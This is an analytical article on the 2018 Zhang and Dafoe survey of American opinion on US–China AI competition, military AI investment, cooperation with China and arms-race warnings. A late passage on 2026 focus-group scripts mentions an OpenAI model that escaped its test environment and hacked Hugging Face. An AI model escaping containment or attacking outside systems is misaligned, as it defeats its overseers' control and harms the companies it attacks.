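# The Zhang and Dafoe survey on US–China AI competition and an AI arms race

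## What was the survey, and how did Americans rate US and Chinese AI?

In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at the University of Oxford, had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 American adults about artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported the answers. Much of the report is about jobs, regulation and trust in institutions. One chapter covers how good Americans think AI research is in the United States and China, whether they think the US should build more military AI, and whether they think it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe used "AI arms race" to mean the two countries investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control.

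The survey is sometimes dated to 2019 because the report came out that January, but YouGov collected the answers between 6 and 14 June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Zhang was then a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale and an affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe was GovAI's director. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the work. In their summary for GovAI, Zhang and Dafoe wrote that they had aimed for breadth over depth, and they called the findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

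The survey asked about China at a time of debate over US–China competition in AI. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world leader and build a core AI industry worth about $150 billion a year by 2030. Avi Goldfarb and Daniel Trefler (2017), in *AI and International Trade*, described an American narrative in which either the US or China would win and the other would lose. Jeffrey Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, listed "China is winning the AI arms race" among the myths about Chinese AI.

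### How the survey worked

YouGov surveys a panel of people who volunteer to answer questions online, so their raw answers would not represent the country. To make the results more representative, YouGov drew a target sample of adults from the 2016 American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey. It interviewed 2,387 panel members and kept 2,000 who matched the target on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers to adjust for groups that were still over- or underrepresented, also taking into account region and the 2016 presidential vote. The percentages below are weighted unless marked otherwise, though weighting made little difference on the capability question. Among those who rated China, 45.4% called its AI research above average, compared with 46.6% before weighting.

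Matching and weighting correct only for differences that YouGov measured. If people who join online panels are better with computers than others of the same age and education, the adjusted sample will still have that bias. The methods appendix from the Center for the Governance of AI lists 735 of the 2,000 respondents as reporting computer science or programming experience, which may reflect this bias, though perhaps many of them interpreted "experience" broadly. Inattention is another weakness, as in most online surveys. The median respondent finished in 13 minutes, and Zhang and Dafoe found that people with unusually short or long completion times tended to select fewer products when asked which ones use AI. Careless answers add noise, which tends to obscure real differences between groups.

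Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered their analysis, meaning that they filed a plan for it on a public website, the Open Science Framework, before they looked at the data. This makes it harder to try one calculation after another until something looks significant. In a later paper on the same survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they wrote only that they had pre-registered "nearly all" of the analysis. They also put the data and code online, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

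Several parts of the questionnaire are survey experiments, in which respondents are randomly assigned to see different things. On the capability question, each respondent rated either the US or China, chosen at random. In a later experiment, random assignment determined which short message about the arms race, if any, each respondent read. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, knowledge and everything else. If respondents rated China higher than the US, the difference would therefore probably be due to the country named in the question, though it could also be due to chance.

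### The ratings

Each respondent rated one country's AI research and development "compared with other industrialized countries". Zhang and Dafoe published the full distribution of answers:

| Answer | US (988 respondents) | China (1,012 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Above average | 36.2% | 45.4% |
| Average | 26.1% | 16.7% |
| Below average | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Don't know | 23.0% | 26.7% |

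Only 10% of respondents gave American AI research the top rating, and 7% gave it to Chinese research. That difference is borderline statistically significant, by a rough calculation that ignores the survey weights. Another 45% rated Chinese research above average, compared with 36% for American research, a gap about twice the margin of error. In total, the share who chose above average or better was 46% for American research and 53% for Chinese research.

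About a quarter of the sample had no opinion, and the size of China's lead depends on whether they are counted. With everyone included, 52.7% of the China group and 45.9% of the US group chose one of the top two answers, a gap of about 7 points. Among only those who gave a rating (73.3% of the China group and 77.0% of the US group), the shares were about 72% and 60%, a gap of 12 points. These last two shares are calculated from the published tables and do not appear in the report itself. Applying the 12-point gap to the whole sample assumes that the people without an opinion would have split the way the others did.

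Zhang and Dafoe took a more cautious approach that kept all 2,000 people in the analysis. They scored the answers from 0 (below average) to 3 (best in the world) and gave everyone who answered "don't know" the average score across both countries. This pulls the two countries' averages closer together. Among those who gave a rating, the published percentages imply averages of about 1.66 for the US and 1.77 for China, a difference of 0.11. Filling in the missing answers with the overall average of about 1.71 shrinks the difference to 0.08, the figure Zhang and Dafoe reported.

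The 0.08 difference has a standard error of 0.03, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. The p-value is 0.01, meaning that if Americans rated the two countries alike, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such surveys. So the difference is probably real. It is also small, as the authors said, equivalent to eight people in every hundred giving China one step more on the scale than they would have given the US.

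Respondents answered "don't know" about 4 points more often for China than for the US, though that difference could be due to chance (p=0.078). If it is real, the people who rated China were a slightly more selected group, perhaps better informed or more confident, which makes the two sets of raters a little less comparable than random assignment would otherwise make them. Zhang and Dafoe repeated the analysis with an adjustment for missing answers and got the same 0.08.

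### Did Americans underestimate both countries?

Zhang and Dafoe concluded in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* that "Americans underestimate the U.S. and China's AI research and development". They wrote that the two countries lead the world by almost any measure of absolute achievement, but only a small minority of Americans called either one the best.

Zhang and Dafoe cited evidence that the US and China lead in AI. At the 2017 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings, 34% of authors worked at American institutions and 23% at Chinese ones, according to Goldfarb and Trefler. No other country had more than 5%. A Chinese industry study from the same year placed 42% of the world's AI companies in the US and 23% in China. The largest technology firms working on AI were also American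 or Chinese.

To show that the US was nonetheless well ahead of China, Zhang and Dafoe cited an estimate by Ding, who worked at the same center. Ding's "AI Potential Index" was the simple average of a country's estimated shares of the world total in four areas: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector.

| Ingredient | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
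| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index (average) | 17 | 33 |

The claim that China had about half of America's capability comes from this index. Ding called it a first cut, and some of the inputs are crude. Data, for instance, is measured by each country's share of the world's mobile phone users. Weighting the inputs equally was also a choice. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each other input for China to draw level, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact ratio.

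The pieces of evidence overlap more than readers of the chapter might expect. Ding's research row uses attendance at the same conference (in 2015), and his commercial row uses the same 42% and 23% of companies. The conference counts also differ. For the 2012 meeting, Goldfarb and Trefler found 41% American authors, while the Japanese count that Ding relied on gives 49%. Still, the US ranks first, with China behind it, on all of these measures except data, and it is hard to think of a third country that would have displaced either in 2018.

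Even granting all that, the charge of underestimation fits Americans' ratings of the US much better than their ratings of China. If the US was the best in the world, then 10% of respondents got the answer right and 67% placed the US too low. China could not also be the best, and on Ding's figures the correct answer for it was "above average", which 45% of respondents chose. Another 7% placed China too high, and only 21% placed it too low.

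Even there, "underestimate" may be too strong a word. Zhang and Dafoe judged by absolute rather than per-capita achievement, but the question did not tell respondents to do so. Americans also seem to be modest about their science in general. When Pew Research Center (2015) asked adults about US scientific achievements as a whole, 15% called them the best in the world and 39% above average, close to the 10% and 36% for AI. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society, 45% said "best in the world". Zhang and Dafoe noted the similarity between the public's ratings of US AI and US science. It suggests that the low ratings for AI reflect how Americans rate their country's science in general as much as what they believe about AI.

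### Separate ratings and direct comparisons

The table is only indirect evidence that Americans thought China was ahead, because no respondent was asked to compare the two countries. Someone who would have rated research in both countries "above average" could still have believed that the US was comfortably ahead. People may also judge the two countries by different standards. "Above average" for China might mean "better than I would have expected", while the same person holds the US to the standard expected of a leading country. Zhang and Dafoe noted the lack of a direct comparison and wrote only that the results "lean towards the perception that China is superior".

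A month earlier, Brookings, a Washington research institute, had asked directly which country was the leader in AI, and more people named the US than China. In its poll of 1,535 adult internet users between 9 and 11 May 2018, 21% named the US, 19% Japan and 15% China, while 35% did not know or did not answer. Besides asking a different question, Brookings used Google's survey platform, weighted its sample to the population of internet users by gender, age and region only, and let respondents pick from a list of several countries. Still, if most Americans had firmly believed in June that China was ahead, it would be odd for more of them to have named the US, and Japan, than China in May.

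Japan's strong showing may also help explain why so few of YouGov's respondents called either the US or China the best in the world, because anyone who thought first of Japanese robots had a reason to rate both countries a step lower. Neither survey tested this.

Zhang and Dafoe cited the Brookings poll in support of their result, describing it as finding that Americans expected China to be on a par with the US in ten years. But Brookings asked which country would lead in ten years, and 21% said the US, 20% said China and 35% gave no answer. The public was split over who would lead, and few people may have expected a tie. The poll does show that more Americans saw China as a future leader than as a current one. That expectation had some basis, since Goldfarb and Trefler's conference figures show the Chinese share of authors rising from 10% to 23% in five years. Some people who rated China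 highly in the YouGov survey may have been thinking more about how fast it was advancing than about where it stood.

When asked directly which country is more advanced in AI, Americans have since become more likely to name China. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that they were three times as likely to name China as the US. In a talk given while the Chinese company Baidu was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, Ding again called the belief that China was ahead or about to overtake the US flawed, and said Americans had a history of overstating their rivals' technology.

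Such beliefs can matter for policy. Zhang and Dafoe warned that exaggerating China's capability could worsen tensions between the two countries, and they proposed testing how accurate information would change opinion. A second Brookings poll, of 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018, suggests that beliefs about rivals can affect support for military AI. Asked whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, 30% said yes and 39% no. Asked the same question given that adversaries were already developing them, 45% said yes and 25% no. The poll didn't name an adversary. It also didn't randomly assign the two wordings to separate groups, so the shift is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

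## Did Americans want to race China, cooperate with it, or both?

About half of Americans agreed that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and about half agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other, and perhaps a quarter of the public, or slightly more, wanted both.

### The two statements

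Every respondent first read a short passage about how "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Three of the four randomly assigned groups then read an extra message, and the fourth served as the control. Everyone then rated two statements, in random order, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

The investment statement was that the US should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this may make the arms race worse. Its examples were more AI research funding for the military and universities, and work with American technology companies on military AI. The cooperation statement was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this means giving up some American advantages. Its examples were joint projects between American and Chinese AI labs, and common safety standards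 that both countries would commit to. The full wording is in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. The chapter on China omits the investment examples. They matter a little, since some people may have agreed with the statement because they like the idea of funding universities.

People readily agree with a policy that seems to have no downside, so it was sensible to include one in each statement. But the downsides are vague. The investment statement gives no amount for the extra funding, and in the cooperation statement, "some of the U.S.'s advantages" could mean anything from sharing research to losing a military lead. The cooperation statement also doesn't specify what China would give up in return or whether it would keep its word. People who disagreed with it might have objected to giving up advantages, distrusted China or opposed cooperation in principle, and their answers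 don't show which.

### What the control group answered

The control group's answers are the best guide to opinion without any added persuasion. These are the weighted percentages for its 510 members:

| Answer | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 23.4% | 22.3% |
| Somewhat agree | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| Somewhat disagree | 8.9% | 8.3% |
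| Strongly disagree | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Don't know | 13.3% | 13.6% |

In this group, 49% agreed with each statement, while 14% disagreed with the one on investment and 16% with the one on cooperation. The margin of error is between four and five points, so the group showed no clear preference for either policy.

Zhang and Dafoe said the public weakly agreed with both, which seems right. Neither policy had majority support, because more than a third of respondents were neutral or had no opinion. But among those who took a side, more than three-quarters supported whichever policy they were rating. There was little organised opposition to either idea in June 2018, and probably few people had settled opinions.

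### How many people wanted both?

The table can't show whether the same people agreed with both statements. These figures could also come from a public split between people who wanted only investment and people who wanted only cooperation.

Across all 2,000 respondents, the correlation between the two answers was −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. A public of hawks and doves would have produced a strongly negative number. Squaring −0.05 gives 0.0025, so answers to one statement account for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in answers to the other. Knowing that someone favoured cooperation would barely help in guessing their view of military investment. The correlation was −0.06 in the control group alone and most negative, at −0.12, in the group that read the war-risks message, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

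Some respondents may have seen a trade-off between the policies even if the correlation between support for them is near zero. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which pushes the correlation up. If others saw a trade-off, that would push it down, and the two effects could roughly cancel. Asking everyone to rate each statement separately can't rule this out.

Zhang and Dafoe also wrote that 29% of those who agreed that the two countries should cooperate agreed that the US should invest more in military AI. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. Across all four groups, 48% agreed with investment and 49% with cooperation. If the two answers were nearly unrelated, close to half of those who favored cooperation should have favored investment too.

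Suppose the 29% is right. Then support for investment among everyone else, *s*, has to be high enough to bring the total up to 48%:

0.29 × 0.49 + *s* × 0.51 = 0.48

That makes *s* about two-thirds. Investment would have had 29% support among people who favoured cooperation and about 67% among people who did not. If we count each person only as agreeing or not agreeing, the correlation would be about −0.38. The published correlation could still be consistent with this split, because it uses all five points of the scale, and an odd enough mixture of strong and neutral answers could bring it back towards zero. But that would be a strange pattern, and the split would undercut the point that the 29% was meant to support, that many people did not see the policies as mutually exclusive.

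More likely, 29% is the share of *all* respondents who agreed with both statements. If the answers were unrelated, that share would be about 24% (0.48 × 0.49), or about 27% if the same people answered "don't know" to both statements. The reported figure is slightly higher than either. On this reading, about 59% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investment. This is a guess, which a single cross-tabulation of the public data would settle. Until someone does that, the correlation is safer to quote.

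### Is it consistent to want both?

The two "even if" clauses seem to conflict. A person who agrees with both accepts a worse arms race to keep up with China, but also accepts giving up advantages to avoid an arms race.

As the survey worded the questions, someone could support both investment and cooperation without contradiction. The investment was meant to keep the US from falling behind China, and cooperation might require giving up some of America's advantages. A country with a lead can give up part of it and still not be behind. This reasoning applies less well to people who thought China was already level or ahead, and the ratings of the two countries' research suggest that many did.

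Someone might support both investment and cooperation because they hope that talks succeed but want the US to be prepared if they fail, or because they think China will offer more to a strong rival than to a weak one. Some of the examples are also compatible. The US could fund military AI research while agreeing with China on safety standards, since both countries have reason to fear an accident. More recently, Gallup found that Americans' support for the US military developing AI-enabled weapons depends on whether other nations develop them first. For people who think this way, the case for investment weakens if cooperation persuades China to hold back.

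Zhang and Dafoe took a different view, and suggested that future research test op-eds or videos explaining that US investment in military AI "will decrease the likelihood of cooperation with China". They treated this claim as something the public needed to learn and did not argue for it in the chapter. There is a reasonable case for it. Chinese officials can't easily tell whether new American systems are for defence or attack, so they may assume the worst and build more of their own, which would give each side less reason to trust the other. If American companies do more military work, joint research with Chinese labs also becomes harder to justify in either country.

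But it's unclear how strong this effect is, or whether the bargaining power gained from investment outweighs it. That probably depends on what the money buys, and the statement covers everything from university grants to weapons. So it seems too strong to call agreement with both policies a misunderstanding. The survey didn't ask whether people thought investment would make cooperation harder. Some may have considered this and decided it wouldn't, while others may never have thought about it. Later polls that force a choice between the policies show which one people prefer, but they don't measure whether people see a trade-off either.

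### Where did people think cooperation was possible?

Respondents also estimated how likely cooperation was, which is different from saying whether they wanted it. Each saw three of five AI issues, chosen at random, and judged how likely it was that the US and China "can cooperate" on each. They answered in ranges, such as 40–60%, which Zhang and Dafoe converted to midpoints. Zhang and Dafoe reported the highest and lowest averages, 48% and 40%. The other figures below are calculated from the published answers, and any averages among them exclude people who gave no estimate.

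| Issue | Average likelihood | Said below 40% | Said above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 48% | 32% | 28% |
| Preventing AI cyber attacks | 45% | 37% | 25% |
| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 43% | 37% | 23% |
| Supporting people who lose their jobs to automation | 40% | 44% | 19% |
| Stopping AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties | 40% | 45% | 18% |

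Zhang and Dafoe fairly say in the chapter's heading that Americans "see the potential" for cooperation on some of these issues, but on all five, more people put the chances below 40% than above 60%. The order of the issues is more informative than the exact average percentages. Discussing different questions with the same kind of scale, Zhang and Dafoe warned that people may have spread their answers around the middle option, and that the likelihoods should not be taken literally.

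Zhang and Dafoe called the low figure for surveillance unsurprising, given the two countries' different positions on human rights. That may be part of the reason, but people were just as doubtful about cooperation on living standards for displaced workers, where there is no such obvious clash. Perhaps people saw both as domestic matters. They were somewhat more hopeful about cooperation on safety and cyber attacks, where one country's failures can hurt the other.

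Zhang and Dafoe pointed to signals at the time from the Chinese government, companies and academics that they were willing to cooperate on banning autonomous weapons, building safe AI and sharing research. Baidu had also just become the first Chinese company to join the Partnership on AI, a US-based group that studies AI's effects on society.

Doubts about cooperation are another possible reason people supported both policies. Half the public wanted the US to work hard at cooperating, but on every issue fewer than three in ten thought cooperation was more than 60% likely. Someone who wants an agreement but doubts it will happen has good reason to support investment as well, in case it doesn't. The published tables don't show whether the doubters were the ones who favoured investment.

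### How worrying was an arms race compared with other AI problems?

In another part of the survey, each respondent considered five of 13 "governance challenges", again chosen at random. For 766 people, one of the five was to "prevent escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race". They estimated how likely it was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully.

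On average, respondents put the likelihood at 60% in the US and 63% worldwide, and 56% called the issue very important. They were about as concerned about everything else on the list, with the share answering "very important" ranging only from 53%, for failures of critical AI systems, to 64%, for data privacy. Answers varied much more by age than by issue. About 85% of people over 73 called each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

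Zhang and Dafoe ranked the challenges by multiplying average likelihood by average importance, which was scored from 0 to 3. Worldwide, the arms race scored 0.63 × 2.52, or about 1.60, which put it eighth of 13. In the US, it tied with hiring bias and disease diagnosis. Its exact rank means little, because the challenges ranked fifth to tenth worldwide all scored between 1.58 and 1.63. The top four (surveillance, digital manipulation, cyber attacks and data privacy) stood out more clearly, with scores of 1.80 or more. They had also been getting a lot of media coverage at the time.

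The ranking method may also rank the arms race too low. In their later paper, Zhang and Dafoe noted that respondents rated critical AI failures, described as possibly killing a tenth of humanity, as less important than AI that acts against its users' values. They concluded that people were already rating dangers as less important if they seemed unlikely. If so, multiplying importance by likelihood counts likelihood twice, which penalises any problem whose worst outcomes are severe but improbable, such as an accidental war between the US and China.

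The description of this challenge also affects how to read the control group's answers, because it is nearly word for word the same as the war-risks message. Respondents given this challenge read a warning that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they do not fully understand, leading to catastrophic accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons. Zhang and Dafoe listed their results roughly in questionnaire order, with the governance challenges before the arms-race experiment. If respondents saw them in that order, about 38% of the sample, including many people in the control group, had read the warning before they rated the two statements.

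## Did messages about the arms race change people's minds?

The messages mostly did not change people's minds. Zhang and Dafoe tested three short messages, one of which warned that an arms race could end in catastrophic war. People who read that warning agreed slightly less that the US should invest more in military AI, though the difference could be due to chance. No message clearly changed support for cooperating with China. However, there are reasons to think the survey understated how much such messages can influence people.

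### The messages

Each of the four groups had about 500 people. After the shared introduction, the control group went straight to the two statements, while each of the other groups first read one more text, with a paragraph of argument and a quotation.

The nationalist message said that some leaders in the US military and the technology industry wanted the government to spend much more on AI research to stay ahead of China, and to develop advanced systems with American companies, particularly for the military. It then quoted a leaked memo by a senior official at the National Security Council, which advises the president. In it, the official compared China's AI effort to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and warned that China was on a path to "getting there first".

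The war-risks message said that "some prominent thinkers" feared the two countries, in a race to stay ahead, might deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. They feared this could lead to a catastrophic accident, such as a rapid automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. The message quoted Elon Musk, who called competition between nations for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".

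The common-humanity message opened with the same paragraph but ended with a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" unless people learned to prepare for its risks. He added that, with proper management, researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

None of these texts mentions cooperation with China. Even the common-humanity message includes nothing about interests that Americans and Chinese people share, except Hawking's reference to the good of the world. The experiment tested an argument for investment and two warnings about racing, but no argument for cooperating, so it is not very surprising that support for cooperation hardly changed.

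### What does "27%" mean?

Zhang and Dafoe wrote that the war-risks message decreased agreement with the investment statement "by 27%", but in their report's summary they wrote that it "slightly decreases" support. Both descriptions can be right, because the 27% is a change in an average score, not in the number of supporters.

The score runs from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". As with the ratings of the two countries, "don't know" answers are replaced with the overall average, under the method in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. The scores below are calculated from the published weighted percentages because Zhang and Dafoe showed the effects only in a chart.

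| Group | Respondents | Agreed with investing | Disagreed with investing | Investment score | Cooperation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| War-risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common-humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before rounding, the investment score is 0.614 in the control group and 0.446 in the war-risks group. The difference is 0.168, which is 27% of 0.614. This matches the published figure so closely that it is very probably how Zhang and Dafoe got it. (Leaving out the people who answered "don't know" would give 31%.)

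The drop is the same size as if 17 in every 100 people had moved one step down the scale. It is about 0.15 standard deviations, which most social scientists would call small. A percentage change is less useful here because it depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to 2, the average would fall from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of about 5%.

The share agreeing with investment was only 3 points lower in the war-risks group than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so "by 27%" does not mean that a quarter of supporters changed their minds. The groups differed more in how strongly people felt and in how many were opposed. Strong agreement was 18% in the war-risks group and 23% in the control group, while total disagreement was 20% and 14%. The message may have persuaded some neutral people to object and made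 some enthusiasts lukewarm, but supporters still far outnumbered opponents.

### Could the effect be due to chance?

A rough calculation that ignores the survey weights gives the 0.168 difference a standard error of about 0.07, which puts the effect about 2.4 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of around 0.016. Taken alone, the effect is significant at the usual 5% level, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 5% drop in the score to a drop of nearly half.

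Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, testing three messages against the control group on two statements. Even if no message had any effect, the chance that at least one of six independent comparisons would show an effect as strong as the war-risks one is about 9%. The Bonferroni correction, a common way to account for multiple tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The war-risks effect would not meet the resulting threshold, a p-value below 0.008.

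The Center for the Governance of AI applied this correction elsewhere in the analysis, to ten tests of which products people associate with AI and to thirteen comparisons of risks in the US and worldwide. There is no sign that it did so for the arms-race messages. Correcting for six comparisons may be too strict. Someone interested only in military investment would correct for three, which puts the effect almost exactly at the significance threshold. The effect was also in the expected direction, since an arms-race warning lowered support for military investment, and this makes chance a slightly less likely explanation. The effect is more likely real than not, but it needed to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

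Zhang and Dafoe also compared the two scores within each group. People in the war-risks group agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. Cooperation scored 0.16 higher than investment in the war-risks group and 0.06 lower in the control group. The difference of 0.22 is again a little over two standard errors by a rough calculation. About three-quarters of it came from lower support for investment, so this result largely repeats the earlier one.

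Zhang and Dafoe also wrote that people in the war-risks group were "more likely to view the two statements as mutually exclusive". This seems to rest on the correlation between the two answers, which was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of 0.06 is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a real difference would show only that fewer people supported both policies, not that more people thought one ruled out the other.

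According to the summary, the nationalist and common-humanity messages "failed to affect" people's preferences. Their effects were not statistically significant, but groups of this size would usually be too small to detect an effect of 0.1. The evidence is more informative for the nationalist message, which probably didn't raise support for military AI by much. That group's investment score was slightly lower than the control group's, with a confidence interval for the difference of about −0.21 to 0.06. Its cooperation score was also 0.09 lower, which is the second-largest difference in the experiment but only about 1.3 standard errors.

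### Why did only one of the warnings work?

The war-risks and common-humanity messages have the same first paragraph, including the parts about automated escalation and nuclear weapons. If that paragraph had turned people against military investment, both groups should have shown the effect. But the common-humanity group scored 0.60, almost the same as the control group.

All 985 people in the two groups read the paragraph, so one way to estimate its effect is to combine the groups. Their average investment score was about 0.09 below the control group's (standard error 0.06), which is not a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the description of a catastrophic accident had little effect by itself.

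The quotations may explain the difference. Musk blamed competition between nations, and supporting the investment statement means accepting more of that competition. Hawking warned about AI in general and then offered some hope, and readers who conclude that good management can make AI safe have less reason to oppose American investment in it. People may also have found Musk more convincing, or World War Three easier to picture than the worst event in the history of civilization.

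The two groups' scores differ by 0.16, which is just significant if tested alone. But anyone making this comparison picked the pair because its results looked interesting, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. The speaker, content and tone also changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused any difference. Testing Musk's words under Hawking's name, and Hawking's under Musk's, would have helped.

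### What everyone had already read

Random assignment, pre-registration and public data make the experiment's results more credible. "Don't know" answers were also about equally common in all four groups, at 12–14% for investment and 13–14% for cooperation. This matters because a message that led some people to stop giving an opinion could have changed the average without persuading anyone.

These strengths make the comparison between groups fair, but the control group wasn't neutral. Its members had just read that an arms race was beginning and that both countries were investing billions of dollars in it. No group read about American and Chinese AI without the words "arms race", so the survey can't show whether describing the situation as a race makes people want to race, which is arguably the most important question about this kind of language.

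The wording of the statements reduced the contrast further. The investment statement includes both the main nationalist argument, that the US must not fall behind China, and the opposing point that investment may make the arms race worse. People in the control group therefore read a short version of both sides before answering. The nationalist message added a leaked memo and an analogy with the atomic bomb to an argument that everyone would read anyway.

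If the governance challenges came first in the questionnaire, about 38% of respondents had already read nearly the same warning. At the extreme, if that first reading had its full effect on them and the message added nothing, the true effect on everyone else would be about 0.27 instead of 0.17. But repetition might have made the warning stronger, and Musk's quotation would have been new to everyone. The public data should allow a direct check by comparing the message's effect on people who saw the earlier item with its effect on those who did not.

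The published questionnaire for this experiment has no question to check whether respondents had taken in the message. Some surely skimmed it, which would weaken any effect. Respondents also answered immediately after reading, and some of those the message persuaded may have forgotten it within a week.

Zhang and Dafoe proposed op-eds and videos about the trade-off between investment and cooperation, citing earlier research on the lasting effects of newspaper op-eds. But they go beyond their evidence in the heading for this part of the chapter, where they present explaining trade-offs as necessary for getting the dangers of an arms race across. The experiment showed that two brief warnings did little, but no group in the survey read an explanation of the trade-off, so the idea that one would do more is still a guess.

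### Later experiments

Other researchers have found larger effects from telling people what rival countries are doing. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied American opinion on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human control. According to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz said in a lecture that once people learned that US adversaries were already developing and deploying these weapons, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away".

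*AI on the Battlefield?*, a later paper based on responses from 2,500 Americans, tested this idea again in another experiment. Telling people that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for the weapons, whether those countries were rivals or allies. Since the effect also held for allies, fear of an enemy seems to be only part of the explanation. Some people may think a weapon is acceptable if other countries are building it, or that it is coming whatever the US does.

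This result seems to conflict with the failure of the nationalist message. The most likely explanation is that every group in the 2018 survey, including the control group, received the same introduction with the news that China was investing billions in military AI, so any effect of that news would have cancelled out in the comparison. If so, the control group's 49% support for investment may already include a boost from the race framing. The policies also differ, because the investment statement covers things like university research, which are much milder than lethal weapons.

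The two experiments' results are more consistent on cooperation. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI in warfare. People apparently became more willing to build the weapons without becoming less willing to restrict them by agreement, which fits the near-zero correlation between support for the two policies in 2018.

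Researchers have also tested the effect of reminding people of the competition itself, though in China and on a different outcome. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised online experiment in which some Chinese internet users read about the two countries' competition in AI or about US sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Reading this made them more willing to share their personal data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and people with a college education, and the paper concludes that nationalism is the likely reason. This is some evidence that reminding people of technological rivalry can change what they will accept, though Americans might not react the same way. The YouGov survey could not detect this kind of effect.

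Later research on warnings fits the weak results of 2018 fairly well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily oppose its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found to its authors' surprise that people who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its military use more. This correlation suggests that some people who find AI dangerous want their own armed forces to have it, but it doesn't show that warnings backfire.

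Who gives the warning may matter too. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with American liberals and conservatives in the summer of 2026, reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Its first script used warnings from Musk and the heads of two other AI companies as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment that summer and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Engagious reported that this script had a sizable persuasive effect.

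That comparison is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the two scripts differed in other ways and sessions vary for many reasons. Still, it suggests a plausible weakness in the 2018 messages, which relied on a famous person's word that there was a risk of catastrophe. In June 2018 there was no comparable incident to describe.

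## How did the results enter the debate, and what do later polls show?

Researchers have cited the survey mostly for its findings on trust, jobs and what people think AI is. They seem to have used its findings on China much less, even though the argument over US–China AI competition has become more prominent since 2018. Pollsters now often ask Americans about AI and China, but their questions are hard to compare with those from 2018.

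### Who used the China findings?

According to GovAI's page for Zhang and Dafoe's report, Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and MIT Technology Review featured it. This isn't evidence that the China findings reached many readers, because journalists could have focused on other findings, such as Americans' distrust of Facebook.

Zhang discussed the China findings on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, in the month the report came out. The host asked why respondents had rated each country separately. Zhang said that Pew had asked about scientific achievements in the same way, and that people asked which country leads can name only one, while separate ratings show how highly they think of each.

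Zhang also said that Americans "don't seem to understand that there's a trade-off" between military investment and cooperation, and advised policymakers who want to prevent an arms race to explain the trade-off. The survey never asked about it. When the host suggested that people might simply hope the US could do both, Zhang said the question needed further investigation.

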